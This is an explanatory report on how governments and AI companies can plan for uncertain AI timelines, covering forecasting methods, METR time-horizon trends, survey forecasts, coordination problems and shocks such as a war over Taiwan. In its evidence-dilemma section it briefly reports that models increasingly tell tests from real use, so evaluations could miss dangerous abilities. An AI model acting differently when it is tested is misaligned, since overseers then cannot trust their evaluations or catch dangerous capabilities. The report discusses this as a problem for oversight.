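# Planning and coordinating on AI when the pace of progress is uncertain

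## Why the pace of AI progress is hard to plan around

Governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have to settle laws, budgets and safety measures before anyone knows how quickly advanced AI systems will improve, because many of these measures take years to set up. Companies train these systems for general use, and people apply them to programming, research, office work and many other tasks. Informed people disagree by decades about when such systems will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans.

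Suppose a ministry decides in October 2026 to build a national programme that tests the most capable models before their release. It needs a law that gives its inspectors access to the models, secure computers to run them on, and several dozen specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. All this takes three years, so the programme opens in October 2029. The minister has one forecast that AI will automate AI research in 2027 and another that general AI will arrive around 2050. The programme would open two years late if the first forecast is right and about two decades early if the second is.

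Serious people disagree about when AGI will arrive. A RAND Corporation study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that some heads of AI companies expect it within one to four years, while the median forecast in the latest large survey of AI researchers is 2047.

Three years is a long time in this field, whichever of those dates one uses. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study of leading systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the study, it doubled every four to seven months. If the trend holds for the 36 months of the ministry's building work, the time horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(36/d), where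 d is the doubling time in months. That factor is about 35 if the doubling time is seven months and 512 if it is four. A time horizon of one hour at the start would grow to roughly a working week in the slow case and about three months of full-time work in the fast one.

Much of the minister's list is useful whichever date is right. Sarma and colleagues consider technical expertise, the ability to evaluate models, the tracking of capability trends and forums for international talks worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by a route nobody is pursuing today. But the date affects what the minister should do first. A minister who takes 2027 seriously cannot wait for legislation and needs borrowed staff and voluntary access agreements within months, while one who is sure of 2050 can start by funding doctorates.

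Other decisions do depend on when advanced AI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if progress is fast, while waiting until jobs disappear to start retraining schemes makes sense mainly if it is slow. Some measures may even help if advanced AI arrives soon but do harm if it arrives later. Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* gives the example of American export controls on AI chips. They may hold China back for some years, but by 2035 they will have given it 13 years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry.

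### Forecast, scenario, plan, trigger

The two documents on the minister's desk are capability forecasts, meaning each gives a probability or a date for AI systems reaching a defined level of ability. If the 2027 date depends on nobody deliberately slowing development, the forecast is conditional, and the condition should be stated with the date.

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future. Planners use scenarios to test their plans and usually attach no probability to them. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes them as a tool for finding a course of action that can withstand a range of conditions, and says they are not predictions. The ministry might write a scenario in which an AI company automates its research in late 2027, then ask what the ministry's half-built testing unit would do that week. Readers easily mistake scenarios for predictions. *AI 2027*,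 a widely read story of very rapid progress, illustrated one early possibility, and Forethought complains that many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction.

The plan is what the ministry will do, and in what order. A trigger is an observation, fixed in advance, that commits someone to a stated action. For example, if independent testers find that an AI system can finish software projects that take a skilled person several weeks, the ministry opens an interim testing unit within 60 days. Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and the measure taking effect, here three years for the full programme and 60 days for the interim unit. If a measure has a lead time of three years, a trigger that is met only on the day a dangerous capability appears comes too late.

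The ministry's three years are also as far ahead as some forecasters will project. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* stops its projections at 36 months, arguing that uncertainty beyond that point compounds until planning based on projections is no longer relevant to decisions. On that view, the ministry has to commit money now to a programme that opens just as the usable projections end.

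### Risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer does not know which houses will burn next year, but it knows from many thousands of past cases roughly how many will, so it can set a premium. This is risk in the technical sense, because the probabilities are known even though the outcome is not. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them.

The ministry can try to treat its problem as one of risk. As a crude simplification, the programme is worth its full value if it opens before transformative AI arrives and nothing if it opens afterwards. If p is the probability that AI arrives first, the programme's expected value is (1 − p) of its full value. The Forethought essay gives a 10% chance of arrival within about three years, which leaves the programme 90% of its worth. It also reproduces a distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, that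 puts 27% on arrival by 2028 and 50% by 2030. For a programme that opens in late 2029, this leaves somewhere between 50% and 73%. The two forecasts also define arrival differently, which makes them harder to compare. The formula is sound, but nobody can tell the ministry which estimate of p to use.

Sarma and colleagues give reasons to doubt that better data would settle when AGI will arrive. AGI has not arrived yet, so nobody can check who is good at forecasting it. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions. Even when the definition of what is being forecast stays the same, the framing of the survey question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy. They range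 from a stall in progress to systems that match or surpass humans at cognitive work by 2030, and the analysis treats all four as plausible.

Parts of the problem are closer to ordinary risk. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, so some of the supply of computing power is visible well in advance. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals. It is much harder to predict what AI abilities those inputs will produce, and when.

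Sources disagree about how to plan under this uncertainty. Forethought argues for using a very broad probability distribution and making ordinary rational choices based on it, while the appliedAI Institute declines to assign probabilities. A broad distribution is probably better for a single decision-maker, since it stops a minister from picking whichever credible date suits the budget. Forethought's essay illustrates this mistake with a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on because the experts also find it credible that it won't. A broad distribution helps less when several parties must act together, because they would first have to agree on the distribution, and they don't.

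### Two ways of being wrong

The ministry can prepare for rapid progress that does not come. Doing so takes money and staff away from present problems, but badly designed rules do more of the damage. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that large companies can carry and start-ups cannot, barriers to open-source development, limits that severely hamper defensive uses of current AI, and research that is never started, which does not show up in any statistics. Forethought adds that there is political damage too, because when a widely quoted year passes without incident, the public stops taking the people who quoted it seriously. A ministry that justified its budget with forecasts for 2027 may struggle to win support in 2032, when it might well have a better case.

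If the ministry is instead caught unprepared, companies deploy systems with dangerous abilities before anyone has safeguards for them, and governments respond with whatever they can do in a week, which tends to be blunt. In the labour market, unemployment insurance and retraining programmes need years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for mass layoffs before it starts will leave people without cover when layoffs are at their worst.

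People often argue that the second error does far more harm than the first, so everyone should plan for the early date. This is persuasive for the testing unit. If AGI takes until 2050, the ministry will have spent some money on people who understand AI, and they will have had plenty of current models to examine. But as a general rule, the argument could justify almost any precaution, however unlikely to help, if the possible catastrophe were large enough. It also tends to undercount the harm from excessive caution, which is harder to see than a disaster because it is spread thinly over people who never learn of it. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on the shorter of the plausible timelines and let labour policy respond to observed effects, provided the means of responding already exist. Planning for the shorter timeline seems right for building the capacity to test and monitor,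 but the case is much weaker for bans or licences that a later government would find hard to undo.

Which error is more likely today depends on who is planning. Forethought thinks governments and the wider world hedge too little against advanced AI arriving early, but that AI safety specialists may be betting on it rather than just hedging.

### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of deciding whether to wait for better evidence. A government that acts early on weak evidence may lock in measures that do nothing or do harm, but if it waits for strong evidence, that evidence may come too late to use.

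The dilemma arises because, as Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition, the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their own report lagged too, since it appeared in February 2026 but drew on evidence published before December 2025. Over the preceding year, according to the report, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete had grown from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour.

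Acting early has already gone wrong in a small way. Several governance schemes use the computing power that went into training a model to decide whether it needs extra care. Developers have since found that they can raise performance by using more computing power while the model works on an answer, which a threshold on training does not count.

Waiting assumes that the evidence will turn up, but some of it may not. Developers keep much of what they know about their models private, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous ability. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that insisting on evidence before acting can also make the evidence harder to gather. For example, the ministry's law would compel developers to open their models to inspectors. If parliament refuses to pass it until somebody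 proves the danger, the inspectors, who are best placed to look for proof, never get access. The view that evidence should come first has a broad range of supporters. The paper cites Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, for the view that there is too little evidence of AI discrimination to warrant policy action. His objection is stronger against rules that restrict what companies may build than against rules that make them report what they have found.

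Developers face the dilemma too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. The company addresses some risks now and defers others until it is clearer how the relevant capability will arise, because safeguards are much easier to design at that point. This is sensible, but it relies on safety research keeping up, so that the company foresees a deferred risk before it becomes real. That could fail if AI capabilities jump suddenly.

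*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies act on the best evidence available, state what is uncertain, and review their arrangements every three or six months. Xavier would add "if-then" rules that tighten controls when specified abilities or incidents appear. He acknowledges that the framework is untested, but it would at least mean the ministry didn't have to predict correctly in October 2026 what AI will be like in October 2029.

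### When the result depends on others

So far the ministry has planned without considering other parties, but developers, governments and evaluators all affect the outcome. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the systems and know more about them than they publish. Governments make the rules and increasingly treat AI as a matter of economic and strategic strength. Evaluators test models and track their progress from outside the companies. METR and Apollo Research are independent evaluators, while the UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government.

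What a developer or government gains from a precaution depends on what the others do. A developer that holds back a new model for three months of extra testing keeps its place in the market if its competitors do the same, and the public gets safer products. Otherwise, it loses customers, and people use the competitors' less tested models anyway. Bengio and colleagues note that states are in much the same position, since a government is less willing to slow its own industry when it believes that others will not slow theirs.

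Different forecasts make this worse, because they lead developers to disagree about how much a delay matters. If time horizons double every seven months, a three-month delay sets a developer back by a factor of about 1.3. If they double every four months, the factor is nearly 1.7, and a company that expects AI to automate AI research within the year may think those three months decide everything. A rival that expects slow progress sees only a quarter's delay in revenue. It can then mistake the first company's alarm for a pretext, while the first company mistakes its calm for recklessness.

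Most governments have little direct control over AI development. According to estimates that the United Nations panel cites, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most other states lack the expertise even to assess such models. If the ministry is outside the United States and China, its inspectors will mostly have to ask foreign companies for access, and those companies' governments may be planning around the 2050 forecast.

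A shared forecast sometimes helps people coordinate. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the growing number of components on a chip. The semiconductor industry turned it into a shared timetable, and companies, investors and governments planned around it for years. But chip makers all wanted to keep to that timetable. If two rivals both come to expect advanced AI in 2027, each may conclude that it has to get there first. The shared forecast would then make advanced AI arrive sooner without helping the rivals reach an agreement.

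Joint measures also take longer to arrange. Bengio and colleagues list long negotiations among the drawbacks of international coordination, along with some loss of sovereignty and less room for national experiments. If the ministry needs three years to build its programme alone, it should expect to take longer with partners, and those whose forecast is 2050 will see the least reason to hurry.

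## How forecasts of AI capability are built

The minister's two forecasts, for 2027 and for 2050, come from different people using different methods. Some forecasters measure how fast AI systems are improving and extend the trend. Others model the causes of the trend, including AI's contribution to AI research. Survey organisations ask panels of people what they believe. Each method combines measurements with choices, which account for much of the gap between the dates.

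### Extending a trend

Forecasters most often use the trend in METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

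The fitted chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 2025 paper found that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. A system with a 16-hour 50% horizon should therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours, and 20% of the time on tasks of 80 hours. Real results are less smooth than the curve. On tasks close to the two-hour horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

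The forecast time to reach a longer horizon is the number of doublings from today's horizon multiplied by the doubling time. Going from 16-hour tasks (two days' work) to 160-hour tasks (about a month's) takes log₂(160/16) ≈ 3.32 doublings. METR (2026) published three doubling times in January, which differ in how far back the data go.

| Data used | Doubling time | Wait from 16 to 160 hours | Date, if a system reaches 16 hours on 1 January 2027 |
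|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 294 days | October 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 435 days | March 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 653 days | October 2028 |

The choice of starting year alone more than doubles the wait. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes facing this choice in her January forecast for the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours, by judgement rather than calculation, because the recent trend might be faster.

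*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, argues that the fast pace since 2024 will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR, however, had seen no slowdown in its own data. The long series covers more years, but it starts with systems that have little in common with today's. I would not want a ministry to pick one row and discard the others.

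The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The trend became steeper because METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR published these doubling times before March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its fitting.

Even the starting point of a forecast is uncertain. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a system can do and some that it cannot, because otherwise it can't put an upper limit on the system's ability. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of those. Its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with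 a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, more than it takes to go from 16 to 160 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score the answers. METR equates a two-hour task with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because an employee who knows the project would need less time. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group.

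His criticism casts more doubt on the length of the horizons than on how fast they grow. If the people METR timed were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. If the errors grow with the length of the task, however, the doubling time is wrong too. Nobody can rule this out, because METR had to estimate most of the human times for its longest tasks.

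Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that agents can handle much longer tasks in tests than in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for flawed tasks and tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 41 times greater than Google's figure and 33 times greater than OpenAI's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, real work would lag the benchmark by about 15 months at the fastest of METR's doubling rates and 33 months at the slowest. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the lag longer.

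The choice of success rate matters here. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So the length of task that the agents finish about a third of the time at least doubled in seven months, which is roughly METR's long-run pace or better. The same agents still fail too often on short tasks to work on them unsupervised, which is why Naam's 80% figures look so poor. The OpenAI figures are probably more relevant to a company that can check the output and try again, while Naam's are more relevant to a ministry asking whether AI can run a process unsupervised.

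In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer tasks, including some that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that when AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. If AI gets better at coding much faster than at choosing what to work on, a single trend line cannot show when AI will take over research.

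### Modelling what drives the trend

Some forecasters try to deal with this by building structural models, which represent the causes of progress separately. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, allowed for better software, and got a median of 2050 for AGI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, starts from METR's measurements instead. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation built around "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it.

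The simulation begins with the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It starts from a guess at the time horizon such a system would need, then works out how much effective compute would produce it. Shortages of chips, energy, money or recruits could slow METR's trend, and AI's own help with research could speed it up, so the simulation does not assume that the trend continues unchanged. It also allows later doublings of the horizon to come more easily than earlier ones. The reasoning is that an AI system will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which requires the horizon to become infinite at some point.

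Once AI can do all the coding, a company can set up experiments faster, but it still needs computing power to run them and someone to decide which are worth running. The next part of the simulation therefore tracks "research taste", the skill of setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This part ends at the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI.

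After that, the pace of progress in the model depends on two opposing effects. AI systems with better research taste get more out of each experiment, which helps to build systems with better taste still. Meanwhile, new ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, and the climb to superintelligence, often called takeoff, can take only months. If it doesn't, progress slows until more computing power is available. Running the simulation many times with different settings produces a spread of dates.

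By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had lost some confidence in time horizons as the anchor for the coding stage. They write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they do not know what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they expect uplift minus one to grow exponentially. They also use a forecast based on company revenue, and each author chooses how to weight the methods.

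The simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or a little over 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table changes one number at a time, using other values that the update mentions.

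| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The definition of the target hardly matters in this method, since raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. This is an advantage over time horizons. The uncertainty is instead about how much AI speeds up programmers today. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought the figures too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an internal survey. Kokotajlo's value of 2 is a judgement between sources that disagree. METR's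 *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds a difficulty that will get worse: many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so timing one task no longer captures the benefit.

Other parts of the model depend even more on judgement. METR measured the time horizons, and there are records of past growth in computing power, but the modellers mostly had to guess how quickly research taste will improve, how fast ideas will run out and whether the horizon trend will bend upwards. They say that many of their parameter values are intuitive guesses. They also adjust the model's results. In December 2025, Lifland's results from the model showed a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years. He raised this to 60% because the model leaves out automated chip production, among other things.

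### The critique of the earlier model

In 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the code of the model that accompanied *AI 2027*. Much of his criticism concerns the "superexponential" trend, to which *AI 2027* gave roughly 40% probability. In this trend, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. This total stays below 45 months however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, even if it starts at a nanosecond.

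One forecaster thought a superhuman coder, the earlier model's milestone, needed a horizon of ten years of work, and another thought six weeks was enough. From a start of 15 minutes, and counting 2,000 hours to a working year, these are about 16 and 10 doublings away. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the two thresholds arrive 28 months apart. On the superexponential curve they arrive within eight months of each other, although one is 80 times the other. The curve's shape therefore largely determined the forecast dates, yet the 10% figure had been fixed without any uncertainty. Titotal also objected that the arguments given for faster-than-exponential growth did not support this curve in particular.

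Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and accepted several points. He agreed to drop one argument, which if anything pointed towards slower growth, and his revised model put uncertainty on the 10%. He did not accept the broader objections to the method. The later defence, that the horizon must become infinite at some point, is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when, which is what the forecast was meant to estimate. Titotal was right on this point. The forecasters' own August 2026 update lists disagreement about superexponential growth among the main weaknesses of forecasting from time horizons.

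### Asking people

The 2050 forecast comes instead from a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on forecasting questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the 2026 results, defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

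Quoting these years without their condition makes the panel seem to expect AGI sooner than it does. Someone who gave exactly the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and would reach 50% only some years later.

Surveys can reach far more people, but their answers depend heavily on the question. The 2047 median that Sarma and colleagues take from the large survey of AI researchers is for machines that outperform humans at every task. The same survey's median for full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines, was 2116.

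Prediction platforms publish a question with written rules for settling it and combine the probabilities or bets of whoever takes part. An aggregate of two platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, cited in the write-up of the December 2025 model, put a 50% chance on AGI by 2030. Platform forecasts update much faster than surveys, but they predict whatever the rules describe, which may not be what the reader has in mind. Platforms are also weak on the questions a ministry most needs answered, such as how a testing programme would change the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that markets on conditional questions must refund every bet if the condition isn't met, and that they attract few customers. AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about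 a year earlier.

### Different milestones, different dates

Much of the distance between 2027 and 2116 disappears when the milestones stand side by side.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 (three authors, August 2026) |
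| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 (survey of AI researchers) |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can do every job, and the economy has adopted them | 2116 (same survey) |

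A person could expect an Automated Coder in 2029 and the institute's AGI in 2050 without contradiction. Code is easy to check, and AI companies have strong reasons to automate coding first. The institute's AGI, however, is delayed if good practitioners in even one office profession still outperform AI.

Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland use the same definition of an Automated Coder, a shared model and much the same evidence, but they disagree about how AI progress works, and their medians for its arrival are more than two years apart. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that it arrives by April 2030, while Lifland does not reach 90% until October 2070.

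### Reading a distribution

In August 2026, Lifland forecast a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027, a 50% chance before January 2030 and a 90% chance before October 2070. The forecast is skewed towards later dates, with the 90th percentile four decades after the median and the 10th less than three years before it. For the ministry whose programme opens in October 2029, the chance that AI has automated coding by opening day is close to 50%. Quoting only the median would hide both the chance that the programme is far too late and the chance that it is decades early.

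Some readers of the December 2025 model reduced two people's probabilities to a single date. The model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, and these readers concluded that Lifland and Kokotajlo now expected takeoff in the 2030s. That was a fair summary of Lifland's median, which was mid-2032 for coding automation. But he also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until 2085 or later. His median had moved by only about two years, because he had distrusted the earlier model and already placed its milestone in 2030. Kokotajlo had also moved towards later dates, but still felt that coding automation was no more than five years away.

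The summary also went out of date quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their scenario and calculated that takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 if progress continued at the same fraction of the scenario's pace. They expected it to happen later because growth in computing power and staff would slow. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that this was a serious possibility but put the probability at somewhat under 50%.

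The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the August one assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible. A minister who expects governments to intervene, or a war to cut off the supply of chips, should therefore expect later dates, even if both forecasts are right about the technology.

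## Wars, crashes and policy changes that the models leave out

Forecasters who assume no substantial deliberate slowdown do not rule out other events that could change the pace of AI progress, such as a war over Taiwan, a financial crash, or a shortage of chips or power. These are exogenous shocks, which come from outside the forecasting model. Forecasters need to treat regulation, public backlash and deliberate slowdowns separately, because AI progress itself provokes them.

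The same kind of event can be unrelated to AI or a reaction to it. China might attack Taiwan over a declaration of independence, or because it feared American AI. Planners still need to distinguish the two because a war that has nothing to do with AI is about as likely when progress is slow as when it is fast, whereas governments are most likely to step in when progress is fast.

### What the main forecasts assume

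*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which sets out the estimates behind *AI 2027*, assumes no large-scale catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant disruption to supply chains. It also gives an "all-things-considered" forecast, meant to allow for geopolitics and the wider economy. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2027 in one model and 2028 in the other, but 2030 all things considered. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he attributed the extra years to his distrust of the earlier model rather than to possible wars or recessions.

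The newer model accounts only for shortages that tighten gradually, not for a sudden shock such as losing most of the world's chip supply in a week. Lifland again set his own median later than the model's, at mid-2032 instead of late 2030, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short.

The AI Futures Project has been less clear about whether its forecasts account for policy changes. In January 2026, its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* described the all-things-considered forecasts as predictions of what will happen in the world. In August, the project conceded that its authors had not thought much about political slowdowns and that some had assumed there would be none. Its forecasts now explicitly exclude such slowdowns.

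An older forecast does estimate the chance of shocks. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) list ten steps to AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. Five of the steps consist of avoiding a derailment.

| Possible derailment | Chance of avoiding it by 2043 |
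|---|---|
| War, such as an invasion of Taiwan | 70% |
| Pandemic | 90% |
| Severe depression | 95% |
| Regulation | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself, for example when an advanced system advises caution | 90% |

The depression figure, for example, assumes that a depression comes once in 200 years, which gives about a 10% chance of one in 20 years, and that it would have a 50% chance of delaying AI past 2043. Multiplied together, the five figures give a 38% chance that nothing derails progress. The overall estimate of 0.4% is low mainly because of the five technical steps, which alone give about 1.1%, so anyone who finds the result absurd has to dispute the technical estimates. The method also treats derailment as all or nothing, although a war in 2028 might delay AI by three years and AI could still arrive well before 2043.

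People who answer surveys or use prediction platforms are usually asked to forecast what will actually happen, including any effects of wars and laws. A planner who takes a survey forecast of 2050 and adds years for a possible war may therefore count that risk twice. Even a measured trend can include some disruption. For example, METR's long-run series begins in 2019 and covers the Covid-19 pandemic.

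### The Taiwan argument

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that China might well attack Taiwan for reasons other than AI, before the American or Chinese government takes AGI seriously. It criticizes forecasters for mostly assuming that a war over Taiwan would be about AI. In *AI 2027*, China considers an invasion or blockade only in response to America's lead in computing power. In another scenario, China blockades the island in 2034, after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development.

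China is building special barges for landing troops, rehearsing landings with civilian ferries, and holding increasingly frequent exercises around Taiwan that it could quickly turn into a blockade. Observers sometimes say that China's armed forces hope to be ready for a conflict by 2027, their centenary. Slower growth and an ageing population may persuade China's leaders that their best chance is in the next few years, and Xi Jinping, who is in his seventies, would probably like to take Taiwan in his lifetime. None of this means that China has decided on war, and the author claims no expertise on China.

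The essay cites the prediction platform Manifold, whose users gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought the 22% a bit high. Together, these odds imply a risk of invasion of about 10% a year in 2028 and 2029. They probably exclude blockades. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reports that many analysts see a double-digit probability within a decade, which could mean as little as 1% a year. Planners therefore have no agreed estimate for the war or for AGI.

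Leaving out shocks such as wars matters more in longer forecasts. When many forecasters expected takeoff in 2027, they could reasonably ignore a war unrelated to AI, because there was little time for one to start first. If a forecaster's median for AGI is in the 2030s, a war could start years before AGI arrives. The author does not object to models without shocks, as long as forecasters say clearly that they have left them out and, where the risk is substantial, estimate it.

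The essay at first attributed a forecast of takeoff in the 2030s to everyone behind *AI 2027*, and its author corrected this after Kokotajlo objected in the comments. Another commenter doubted that the correction mattered. The forecasters gave at most a 27% chance of an automated coder by January 2028, so a war in 2027 would still come before an automated coder in most of the futures they considered.

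Another objection was that the essay ignored what Taiwan might do to deter an attack. Taiwan has cruise missiles and once ran a secret nuclear weapons programme. A critic replied that China's air defences are strong and that a new nuclear programme would make war more likely. If Taiwan can deter an attack, forecasters should use a lower probability of war, but they still need to state whether their forecasts include the risk of war.

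By the essay's reasoning, leaving out wars, crashes and policy changes mattered less in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If the chance of a war is 10% a year, one is unlikely to happen before AI arrives on that timeline. The essay's argument is still as strong as before for anyone planning around 2035.

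### What happens to chips and money

A war would slow AI mainly by cutting off chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, cites 2021 research that found 92% of the most advanced logic chips were made in Taiwan. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into a working AI chip. Other factories could not quickly take over. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that chip production can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, up to 500 specialised chemicals. One missing input can stop production much further down the chain.

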